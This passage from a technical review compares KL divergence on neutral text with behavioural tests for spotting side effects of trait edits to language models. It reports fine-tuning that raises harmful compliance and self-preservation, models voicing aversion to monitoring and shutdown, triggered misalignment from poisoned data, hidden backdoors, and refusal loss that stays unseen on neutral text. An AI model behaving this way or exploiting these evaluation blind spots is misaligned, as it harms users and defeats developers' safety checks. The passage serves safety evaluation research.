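The forecaster, the best shortcut in this work, needs no steered answers, but it still needs labels. Someone has to list the behaviours, and a judge has to score the ordinary answers before the probes can be built.

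### Shared and trait-specific spillover in fine-tuning

Hunter and colleagues did the same kind of experiment on their 24 traits, which include narcissism, sycophancy, cooperation and power-seeking. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They pushed each model toward one trait at a time in up to four ways:

- a system prompt asking for the trait;
- eight example answers placed in the prompt;
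- fine-tuning on 50 example answers;
- reinforcement learning, with the judge's score for the trait as the reward.

Only the last two change the model's weights. The others aren't edits, but they show whether spillover comes from the trait or the technique.

Across 237 runs that shifted their intended trait, the median ratio of unintended to intended shift was 0.27, and it stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every technique and type of model tested. Larger intended shifts came with more spillover, but the rank correlation was only 0.45, so the size of the intended shift predicts total spillover only weakly.

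Spillover depends on the training technique as well as the trait. Fine-tuning different models toward the same traits produced similar patterns of spillover, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the same traits produced much less similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.42. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the fine-tuning results with a correlation of only about 0.35, and the models' predictions of their own changes reached about 0.24.

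Much of the spillover, however, had nothing to do with the chosen trait. Hunter and colleagues estimated this shared part in two ways. They used the datasets meant to teach "nothing in particular", three for each model, and they averaged the effects of all the fine-tuning runs aimed at other traits. They call this average drift, which is a shift in behaviour and shouldn't be confused with representation drift. For Qwen3.5-9B, three of the shifts were:

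| Trait | Fine-tuned on nothing in particular | Average over runs aimed at other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.15 | +0.72 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.15 | +0.56 |
| Caring about the user | −0.34 | −0.99 |

The two columns show effects in the same direction but of different sizes. The average probably overstates the generic effect, because some of its runs taught traits like spitefulness, which itself raises compliance with harmful requests. The datasets with no particular subject are a cleaner test, and the generic effect on these traits is much smaller with them.

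The average shift also moved Qwen3.5-9B toward its base model. Across the 24 traits, the shift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the two models. Some of that reflects a general pull toward the middle of the scale, but the correlation was still 0.72 after controlling for each trait's starting level. Almost any fine-tuning plausibly undoes part of the training that gave the model its character. This would explain why harmless training data can weaken refusals, since the base model never learned to refuse reliably.

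A scalar footprint is most likely to be useful for the part of the spillover that edits share. Predicting that each fine-tuning run would have the average effect of the others, whatever its trait, gave a correlation of 0.58 with the measured spillover, not far below the 0.71 from copying the result of the same edit on other models. If most edits push a model in roughly the same direction, someone could use behavioural tests once to find that direction and then use a footprint to estimate how far each new edit has gone, though Hunter and colleagues didn't test this.

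They did find a shared shift inside the models on neutral text. In an earlier version of the experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base toward 24 traits and measured the average change in activations over 50 neutral prompts. The changes in all 276 pairs pointed in broadly similar directions, and about half the length of each change lay along one common axis. When they removed that axis, traits that were opposites in the models' behaviour were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs of traits. So the remaining differences between edits on neutral text didn't show which edit made the model kinder and which made it greedier.

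The trait-specific part is more troubling because some of it comes from edits that look harmless. Fine-tuning on cooperative answers raised punitiveness by 0.62 and lowered both agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52. Fine-tuning toward rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57, and toward virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. All the increases appeared in all three models. The largest increase of this kind was in self-preservation, after training a model to claim sentience. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes a similar result by Chua and colleagues, whose models trained on claims of consciousness expressed aversion to monitoring and sadness about shutdown but stayed cooperative on practical tasks, so they would pass an ordinary test of usefulness.

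A good share of the most quoted effect, a 0.84 rise in compliance with harmful requests after cooperative training, may have little to do with cooperation. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B toward other traits raised compliance by 0.56 on average, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the 0.84 is an average over three models. Fine-tuning toward a taste for risk raised compliance by 0.65, which is closer to the 0.56 average.

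Researchers also can't find the dangerous edits by working backwards. If spillover were symmetric, they could train a model to be power-seeking, see which harmless traits rose with it, and avoid training those. But for fine-tuning, the correlation between the effect of training one trait on another and the reverse effect was only 0.18. Hunter and colleagues conclude that developers should repeat safety evaluations after any fine-tuning, even when the training data look benign.

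### What behavioural tests cost

Following that advice takes a lot of compute. By Ong and colleagues' figures, generating and scoring their 128,000 answers per model took roughly 180 to 210 GPU-hours, most of it spent on the judge. Checking a single edit takes much less. Each steering vector accounts for only 1,920 of those answers and about three GPU-hours, and someone with a finished edit would need to test only one strength instead of five. But Sadeghi and Becker's KL budget needed only 200 sentences and no written answers, so people who compare hundreds of candidate edits understandably prefer it.

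Direct testing also takes more work as the number of models grows. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, ran 213 publicly shared fine-tuned models on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. Testing this one disposition required more than 320,000 answers. They labelled each model as safer, riskier or largely unchanged in each category. To avoid repeating such tests, they trained small add-on modules that make a fine-tuned model report how its own safety has changed. On models and categories excluded from training, their best module gave the correct label 56% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 52% for Gemma 3 12B. Always giving the most common label would have scored 48% and 51%, so self-reports can't yet replace direct tests.

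The other weakness is the fixed list of traits, which is also the main reason for wanting a label-free measure. Pope and colleagues partly address this by keeping the behavioural test but dropping the list. The original and edited models answer the same groups of prompts. One AI model reads 20 pairs of answers from a group and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second AI model then uses the hypothesis to guess which model wrote each of a new set of answers. They keep the hypothesis only if the guesses are better than chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

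They tried this on Llama 3 8B after ten ROME edits to individual facts. On a standard set of personality questions, the edited model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" hardly changed. On longer answers to questions from the same set, about 41 of 135 hypotheses held up when tested. The edited model drifted toward politics in Albania and the USSR, which the edits had touched on, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. A full KL divergence might have detected some of this where the probabilities of two tokens didn't, but it wouldn't have shown what had changed. Testing 200 hypotheses on three sets of prompts cost about $18, or $0.09 per hypothesis.

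The method replaces a list of traits with a list of prompts, so it can still miss a change that nothing on the list brings out. In a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter, no hypothesis survived on the personality questions, but about 10 of 50 did on prompts asking the model to complete sentences about people and other entities. Pope and colleagues also warn that testing typical answers will miss rare failures and those that only an attacker would provoke. The language of the prompts matters too. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that steering vectors built from English examples usually kept their intended effect in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, but their side effects tended to grow. With one simple steering method on Gemma 2 2B, the loss of relevance to the user's request was more than twice as large as in English.

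### Relying on a model as judge

Almost all these results come from one AI model grading another. The judges mostly agree with each other. Ong and colleagues' second judge, from a different company, had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first on the scores it repeated, and Hunter and colleagues' reached 0.92. But two judges can share a mistake, so agreement with people is the better check. A member of Ong's team rated answers for 15 of the behaviours by correcting an AI model's draft ratings, without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation with the judge reached the team's threshold of 0.70 on only four behaviours, though agreement was nearly perfect on two of them, empathy and detecting harmful intent. With one rater and 20 answers per behaviour, this is weak evidence either way.

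Agreement between people and AI judges depends heavily on how different the answers are. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), people compared pairs of answers in which the judge had scored one very low for a trait and the other high. They sided with the judge 91% of the time overall, and at least 90% of the time for sycophancy. For individual answers without such a gap, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations between human and AI ratings ranging from 0.60 for guardedness down to 0.14 for deference. Averaging over many answers from each model improved agreement for most traits, but it was still poor for deference.

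Comparing a model with its edited version helps if the judge is always too generous, because it will be too generous to both. It doesn't help if the judge's errors depend on something the edit changes, such as tone. Deference is also close to sycophancy, one of the traits people most want to edit, so a judge may reliably spot a model that has started to flatter and still miss one that gives in slightly more often than before.

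## What a given amount of divergence says about decisions and about other inputs

A KL of 0.05 nats is harder to picture than a one-point rise on a judge's scale from 1 to 4, and papers that report such a figure rarely include how many of the model's choices changed. It is also unclear what a small KL on encyclopedia sentences implies about replies to medical questions or to requests for help with a crime, which someone checking an edit for safety wants to know.

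### From divergence to changed decisions

Felicio ran 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models alongside their originals, using teacher forcing on five kinds of text. For each copy, Felicio recorded the flip rate, the share of positions at which the most likely next token changed.

Total variation was almost equal to the flip rate. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29, with no constant fitted to the data. A total variation of 0.04 therefore means that the model's top prediction changed at about 4% of positions.

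KL needs a conversion:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \kappa\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The factor $\kappa$ ranged from 0.13 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text, so the same KL can stand for very different numbers of changed choices:

| KL (nats per token) | Flip rate at the lowest κ | Flip rate at the highest κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.05 | 2.9% | 12.6% |
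| 0.2 | 5.8% | 25.3% |

On Wikipedia text written by people, a common choice of neutral input, $\kappa$ was typically about 0.46. At a divergence of 0.05 nats on this text, the model's first choice of token changed at about one position in ten.

The square root comes from the way the two quantities grow. Suppose an edit shifts the logits by amounts proportional to a small number $\varepsilon$. The gap between the two leading tokens also shifts in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The first choice changes only where the original gap was smaller than the shift, and the number of such close calls grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$ too. KL, however, grows roughly with the square of a small shift, which is why Sadeghi and Becker interpolated in $\sqrt{K}$. It is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, and near a minimum a smooth function grows that way. At position $t$,

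$$\mathrm{KL}_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(\Delta z_t)$$

where $\Delta z_t$ is the list of logit changes and the variance weights each token by its original probability.

Improvements therefore look larger in KL than in decisions. Felicio tested versions of Gemma 3 trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Compared with ordinary Gemma 3 models rounded in the same way, their KL was 29% to 57% as high and their flip rate was 55% to 77% as high.

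### Why averages from different texts don't compare

Most of the variation in $\kappa$ arises because researchers average KL over tokens first, and anyone converting the result to flips takes the square root afterwards. Suppose every token in one 100-token text has a KL of 0.04, while in another 100-token text ten tokens have a KL of 0.4 and the rest have none. Both average 0.04, but the average of the square roots is 0.2 for the first and 0.063 for the second, so one would expect about a third as many flips in the second.

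Felicio measured this effect with the ratio

$$J = \frac{\text{mean of }\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t}}{\sqrt{\text{mean of }\mathrm{KL}_t}}$$

which is 1 when every token has the same divergence and falls as the divergence gathers in a few tokens. In the example above, $J$ is 1 for the first text and 0.32 for the second. On solutions to school mathematics problems, where most tokens are nearly certain, $J$ was 0.38. On ordinary text it was 0.75. Total variation avoids the problem because it grows in proportion to the shift at every token, so averaging does no harm.

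Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked which copy had the lower KL. Within one model and one kind of text, the copy that had changed more decisions had the lower KL in only 0.2% of pairs. Across models and texts, this happened in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. KL is therefore a safe way to rank two steering vectors on one fixed set of sentences, but total variation or the flip rate is better for comparing results between papers.

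### What the conversion leaves out

None of the 802 copies had a trait edit. Felicio rounded weights, deleted them, removed layers or added random noise, and warns against relying on the conversion for fine-tuning without checking it there first. It may well fail there, because the ratio near 1 depends on changes that resemble random noise, which push the leading token down about as often as up. In Felicio's data, 50.4% of the shifts at close calls went against the leading token. An edit that makes a model more compliant might push the same way at every borderline request. By the same derivation, it would flip twice as many close calls as noise with the same total variation if it always favoured the runner-up, and none if it always favoured the leading token.

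For any edit, if the first choice changes at some position, the total variation there must be at least half the original gap in probability between the top two tokens. In the museum example the gap is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so no edit with a total variation below 0.25 at that position can replace "spring" as the first choice. This also puts an upper limit on the overall flip rate, but a loose one, since the flip rates of real copies were typically about 16% of it.

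A changed decision can also be an improvement, a loss or neither. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma 3 4B. Both had a KL of 0.10 nats on mathematics problems and almost the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33 points and the other raised it by 5.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the two parts of this. Suppose a compressed model's answers change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on $V$ of $N$ questions, and a fraction $f$ of those changes are improvements. Then

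$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

If 100 of 1,000 answers switch between right and wrong, the score stays the same when half of them become right and falls by 6 points when only a fifth do. One study tested 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, mostly on coding, mathematics and following instructions. Across all versions, higher KL divergence was associated with lower scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among versions close to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and the latter was not statistically significant. In these versions, KL still correlated with the number of changed answers, at 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral.

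The correlation with scores vanishes close to the original partly because Nikolić and colleagues defined "close to the original" as below the KL at which the correlation stopped being significant. Another of their tests doesn't depend on that threshold. They took coding problems that exactly one of two compressed models had solved and picked the model with the lower KL on each problem. In five pairings, this identified the model that had solved the problem 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

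### Choices that change the number

Even for one model and one edit, KL depends on how it is measured, and the choice of text has the largest effect. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, KL stayed high throughout the replies to safety prompts but very low on general prompts. Either figure could describe how far the training changed the model. A larger sample of the same kind of text won't resolve this difference. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) found that different random sets of 10,000 passages from one large collection gave very similar values, but they didn't examine how changing the subject or style of the text affects KL.

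The choice of token positions matters almost as much. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chatbots with the base models they came from, using 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. KL was much higher at the first few tokens of the answer than later on. This seems to be because a refusal is easy to continue once it has begun. When Qi and colleagues made the base version of Llama 2 7B start its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2%, although the model had never had safety training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this explanation, in which the later tokens of a refusal already follow from the earlier ones, so training changes them little.

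Undoing safety training also changes the first tokens most. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six training steps it complied with 87.9% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%. This model's refusals typically run to hundreds of tokens, so averaging divergence over the whole reply would dilute a large change at the start. Measuring only the first token avoids this but would miss an edit that changes only later tokens.

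The direction of KL also decides which changes it detects. Suppose that an edit raises the probability of some token from one in a million to one in a hundred, and lowers all the others in proportion. With the original model first, as in most of this work, KL is 0.010 nats. With the edited model first it is 0.082, eight times larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a rule of thumb for the second case. If the edited model does something a small fraction $\alpha$ of the time, and the original did it with a much smaller probability $q$, then

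$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{edited}\,\|\,\text{original}) \approx \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{q}$$

which gives 0.092 here. Putting the original first makes KL sensitive to things the edited model has stopped doing, and putting the edited model first makes it sensitive to things it has started doing. For safety, new behaviour is often the greater worry. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prefer the edited model first for this reason, in the setting of reinforcement learning.

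Leaving out the chat format can invalidate a measurement. Felicio first had chatbots continue raw Wikipedia passages and scored the copies on those continuations. Without the markers that normally surround a user's message, nearly all of the Gemma continuations and about half of those from Qwen3 4B fell into repetition. On such text, $\kappa$ dropped by a factor of about ten. Putting the passages inside the chat format fixed the problem, and Felicio discarded the earlier data.

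Studies also report KL in different units and compute it in different ways. Kishino and colleagues report it in bits per byte of text, with a median of 0.49 for 4-bit rounding. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 1.4 nats per token, more than ten times Felicio's median of 0.108 for 4-bit rounding. The two studies used different models and rounding methods, but the way they computed KL probably matters more. Felicio compared the two distributions at each token, while Kishino and colleagues estimated KL from how unevenly the probabilities of whole passages changed.

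### What a small average can rule out

All of these choices affect what a KL value means on the tested text. Whether that value also limits the change on other text depends on how much of that kind of text the test set contains.

Suppose a fraction $w$ of the neutral set consists of the prompts someone worries about. Let $K$ be the mean KL over the whole set, $K_w$ the mean over the worrying prompts and $K_r$ the mean over the rest. Then

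$$K = wK_w + (1-w)K_r \ge wK_w \quad\Rightarrow\quad K_w \le \frac{K}{w}$$

because $K_r$ can't be negative. If $w$ is zero, $K$ says nothing about $K_w$.

To see what the limit means for behaviour, one can convert it to total variation with Pinsker's inequality, which holds for any two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

Total variation is the most by which the probability of any event can differ between two models, including the event that a reply starts with a refusal. The inequality also holds for averages. Here are the limits for a footprint of 0.002 nats, which is within the range of the budgets that Sadeghi and Becker set for steering:

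| Share of worrying prompts in the set | Highest possible mean KL on them | Highest possible mean total variation on them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 2 | no limit |
| None | no limit | no limit |

Total variation can never exceed 1, and Pinsker's inequality allows 1 as soon as KL reaches 2 nats. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), a statistics paper, lists an alternative that still works there, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

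$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$$

At 2 nats, this only says that total variation is at most 0.93.

One might hope that real edits never come close to these limits. But suppose that a model starts its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time, and an edit cuts this to 5%. Treating the first token as a choice between refusing and complying,

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.05} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.95} \approx 2.9 \text{ nats}$$

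If one position in a thousand is like this and nothing else changes, the average rises by 0.003 nats. That is close to the largest of Sadeghi and Becker's budgets, 0.0028, and far below the 0.108 nats that 4-bit rounding typically causes. A model that had lost nearly all of its refusals could therefore diverge less from the original on neutral inputs than a 4-bit version of the same model.

A position with 2.9 nats of divergence stands out among a thousand near zero, so reporting the largest values alongside the mean requires no extra measurements and sometimes reveals a change that the mean hides. This doesn't help if the set contains no harmful requests, and a set of Wikipedia sentences usually won't. Adding the prompts that matter until they make up a tenth of the set would give a useful limit on the divergence for those prompts, but someone would have to list them.

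### From one token to a whole answer

People read whole answers, and small changes at each token add up. For models that write one token at a time, the KL between two distributions over complete answers is the expected sum of the KLs at each token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\Big]$$

By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two models' distributions over answers to a prompt is the sum of the KL at each token, averaged over answers written by the first model. At 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a KL of 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then puts no limit on how much the frequency of a property of the answers can change. To guarantee a change of no more than 10 percentage points at that length, the KL per token would have to stay below 0.0001. Rounding weights to 8 bits, which is generally regarded as harmless, had a median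 KL of 0.0009 per token in Felicio's data. Over 200 tokens that comes to 0.18 nats, which allows a change of up to 30 percentage points.

These are worst cases, and most edits spread their changes over many small choices that hardly matter. But Qi and colleagues' results suggest how an edit could come close to the worst case. An edit that puts all 2 nats on the first token can cut the refusal rate from 99% to about 13%. The other 199 tokens need no change, because both models continue in the same way once the reply has started, so the average would still be 0.01 nats per token.

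Cohen and colleagues observed something similar when they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to play a teacher in a conversation, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive. They capped the total KL from the base model at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token transcript, and the larger cap works out to about 0.08 nats per token. The trained teacher often said nothing, even after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you", because the student then tended to say nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral rather than negative. Nearly all the KL came from the first few silences. After those, the base model also gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no KL. An AI judge preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat version's in 89% of comparisons.

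One paper recommends considering the total KL of a conversation rather than the KL per token. In its experiments, making the conversations longer while keeping the total the same lowered the KL per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same or rose. However, the training rewarded the model for making the best use of its KL allowance. Editing a chatbot to make it less flattering creates no such incentive, so the changes may be less concentrated.

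Limits on probability also don't account for how bad an outcome is. Kwa and colleagues proved that if a quantity is heavy-tailed, which roughly means that extreme values are rare but not very rare, a distribution with a tiny KL from the original can have an arbitrarily large average. Their construction picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$. The average then rises by about $c$ or more, while the KL shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows. Their theorem is about rewards in reinforcement learning, but the same arithmetic applies to harm. If a few answers in a million could do enormous damage, a small KL doesn't guarantee that the expected damage has stayed the same.

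### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

The coverage table's row with no worrying prompts is a realistic case. Some edits make a model behave badly only when the prompt contains a certain cue. If the neutral text never contains that cue and the two models agree on all text without it, their KL on the neutral text is zero.

Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment, fine-tuned some models to write insecure code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. According to Hunter and colleagues, these models were broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present. Betley's team built in that trigger on purpose, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that triggers can also arise unintentionally.

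They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture, and asked questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?". They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

| Model | No instruction, up to 90% insecure code | With the instruction, 20% insecure code | With the instruction, 90% insecure code |
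|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, the training data were recipes, and those with fish contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes contained fish, the trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions and did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The cue was the feature that separated the bad training examples from the good ones.

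Further training on harmless data weakened the effect but didn't remove it. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations almost never gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the coding instruction, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41%.

Dubiński and colleagues didn't measure divergence, so their experiments don't show that KL on neutral text would have been small. Training on a mixture that is 20% insecure code might well shift ordinary predictions a little. The usual behavioural questions did miss the problem, so triggers are a weakness of behavioural tests as well as of footprints. Behavioural tests still have an advantage, because someone who knows what was in the training data can guess the trigger and try it.

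*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who trains a classifier can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The attacker must control more than the training examples. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker teaches a trigger only through the labels of training examples, a defender with access to the weights can work out the trigger from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and neutral text contains none.

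### Edits that nobody tried to hide

People who rely on neutral text can answer that most edits aren't attacks. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses on every input, and ordinary training doesn't penalize changes to unrelated predictions. A change in disposition should therefore shift all predictions slightly, including the next word of an encyclopedia sentence. The generic drift that Hunter and colleagues found is consistent with this.

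Small shifts should also be easy to detect. Both models read the same text, so sampling noise can't hide a difference, and the main obstacle is numerical error. When Felicio ran the same unmodified model through two different programs, its first choice of token differed at about 0.2% of positions. A rate well above that reflects a real change.

Kishino and colleagues compared 66 publicly shared fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found a median KL divergence of 0.40 bits per byte on general text. Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits, which nobody does to change a model's character, gave a median of 0.44 when measured the same way. The amount of divergence on neutral text alone would therefore not have distinguished the fine-tuning from the rounding.

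The reply is also weaker when the training data includes ordinary examples, as it does in most real fine-tuning. In two of the three models Minder and colleagues tested this way, the trace on unrelated text faded much faster than the false belief. The poisoned recipes are an extreme case of this, because the harmless recipes taught the model when not to misbehave. Nobody in either experiment was trying to hide anything from a measurement on neutral text, but an editor who adds a KL penalty on such text, as MEND does, trains the model to keep the divergence there small.

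Calibrating a footprint once against behavioural tests would work only if the ratio between the shift on neutral text and the shift on the prompts that matter stayed roughly constant across edits. That ratio plainly differs between safety training like that in *SAVeR$^2$*, which hardly moved general prompts, and an edit that moves all prompts about equally. Anyone using a footprint this way would therefore need a separate calibration for each kind of edit, and a new one whenever the mixture of training data changed.

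## Whether divergence and unwanted behaviour rise together

Divergence on neutral inputs is a useful safety measure only if edits that cause more of it also tend to cause more unintended changes in behaviour. A scatter plot of many edits could show whether they do, but a single edit can't.

### The test that would settle it

Take a few dozen trait edits to one model. For each edit $e$, measure the footprint $F_e$, say as the mean KL on a fixed set of neutral texts. Then measure the shift $S_{e,b}$ in each behaviour $b$ on a long list, and average over the behaviours that the edit wasn't meant to change, a set called $B_e$ here:

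$$T_e = \frac{1}{|B_e|}\sum_{b\in B_e}|S_{e,b}|$$

The result to look for is the rank correlation between $F_e$ and $T_e$ across the edits.

The edits should have about the same intended effect, because a mixture of strong and weak edits would produce a high correlation for almost any measure, as in Nguyen and colleagues' steering test. The absolute value also does not distinguish a model that became kinder from one that became crueller, so a safety version should count only harmful shifts.

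Behaviours also start from different rates. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, deals with this by dividing each change by the room left for things to get worse:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r'_b - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

Here $r_b$ and $r'_b$ are the rates of misaligned behaviour before and after fine-tuning. A rise from 2% to 51% and a rise from 60% to 80% both score 0.5. The score cannot exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. A fall from 80% to zero scores −4, which in an average would cancel four behaviours that had become as bad as possible. The benchmark reports each behaviour's score alongside the average, and the separate scores are safer to use.

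Even fifty edits would give a rough answer. An observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with true values from about 0.26 to 0.68.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested whether divergence on neutral inputs and unwanted behaviour rise together in trait edits, so the evidence is partial. Ong and colleagues measured unwanted behaviour, but not divergence, for about 50 steering vectors per model. Yoshida and colleagues did the same for 213 fine-tuned models. In many of their harm categories, the standard deviation of the shift was larger than its mean, which leaves plenty of variation that divergence could explain. Running a few hundred neutral sentences through the same models would have taken very little extra compute in either experiment.

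The evidence is partial and differs by the kind of spillover, which can be a loss of ability, a change of style or a change of values. Divergence tracks large losses of ability and easily picks up changes of style. In a few cases, divergence and changes in values rose together, but no evidence yet shows that a larger divergence goes with a larger change in values.

### Many edits, with a stand-in for behaviour

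The study with the most edits is *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026). A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, ideally stands for one concept. In each of four models, Duan steered 300 features one at a time by adding the feature's direction to the activation at the last token of short Wikipedia passages.

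Duan computed two labels that matter here. One is the mean KL between the next-token distributions without and with steering, which is a footprint on neutral text. The other is collateral spread:

$$\tilde C_f = \frac{\text{mean number of later-layer features that move by more than 0.05}}{\text{mean length of the change in the logits}}$$

The score is the number of later features that steering moves, divided by the length of the change in the logits, so 12 features and a length of 4 give a score of 3. The division is meant to separate a messy feature from one that is merely strong.

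Duan then tried to predict the side effects without steering, from properties such as how crowded the dictionary is around a feature and how strongly the feature's direction feeds into the logits. A combination of such properties had a rank correlation with the number of moved features of 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. How often a feature fires was a poor predictor on its own, with a correlation of 0.14 or less. No single property worked in every model. Crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2, and the direct effect on the logits was the best in Llama. In Llama, the direct effect correlated 0.46 with the number of moved features but 0.67 with the overall size of the effect, so some of its success comes from predicting how strong the effect is.

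To check the predictions, Duan picked groups of 25 to 32 unseen features that the predictor rated clean or messy, and steered them on fresh passages. If KL and collateral spread measured the same thing, they should separate the groups in the same models:

| Model | Collateral spread, "clean" group | Collateral spread, "messy" group | p-value for collateral spread | p-value for KL per unit of effect |
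|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.49 | 4.01 | 0.020 | 0.000001 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.00003 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.433 | 0.450 | 0.002 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, larger dictionary | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

KL and collateral spread agree in GPT-2. They also agree in Llama, in that neither differed significantly between the groups. In Pythia only KL differed, and in Gemma only collateral spread did. Plain KL, without the division, didn't separate the Gemma groups either (p = 0.64).

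This is weak evidence against KL. The groups are small, a high p-value doesn't show that two groups are the same, and the Gemma difference in collateral spread is only 4%. More importantly, collateral spread is only a stand-in for unwanted behaviour, since it counts internal features that moved, and nobody scored what the steered models wrote.

### Models trained on unhealthy choices

The clearest case of divergence and unwanted behaviour rising together comes from Milano and Marocco's *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on invented everyday scenarios, such as a friend cancelling plans at the last minute. Each scenario came with two healthy and two unhealthy reactions, and the model had to choose one by number. One version of each model learned to pick depressed reactions, another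 paranoid ones and a third healthy ones.

They then compared the next-token distributions of the unhealthy and healthy versions after two kinds of unfinished sentence. Some came from a psychological test ("I feel"), and others were unrelated facts ("The capital of France is"). Besides KL they used Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each distribution with the midpoint $m$ between them:

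$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

JSD is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. For the museum edit it is 0.007, about a quarter of the KL. These are the averages over ten prompts, in nats:

| Model and training | KL, psychological | KL, factual | JSD, psychological | JSD, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
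| Llama, depressed | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Llama, paranoid | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, depressed | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, paranoid | 1.44 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The divergence on factual sentences is two to five times the 0.108 nats that Felicio found for 4-bit rounding, though the texts and methods differ. Anyone measuring divergence on such sentences would probably have noticed that these models had changed.

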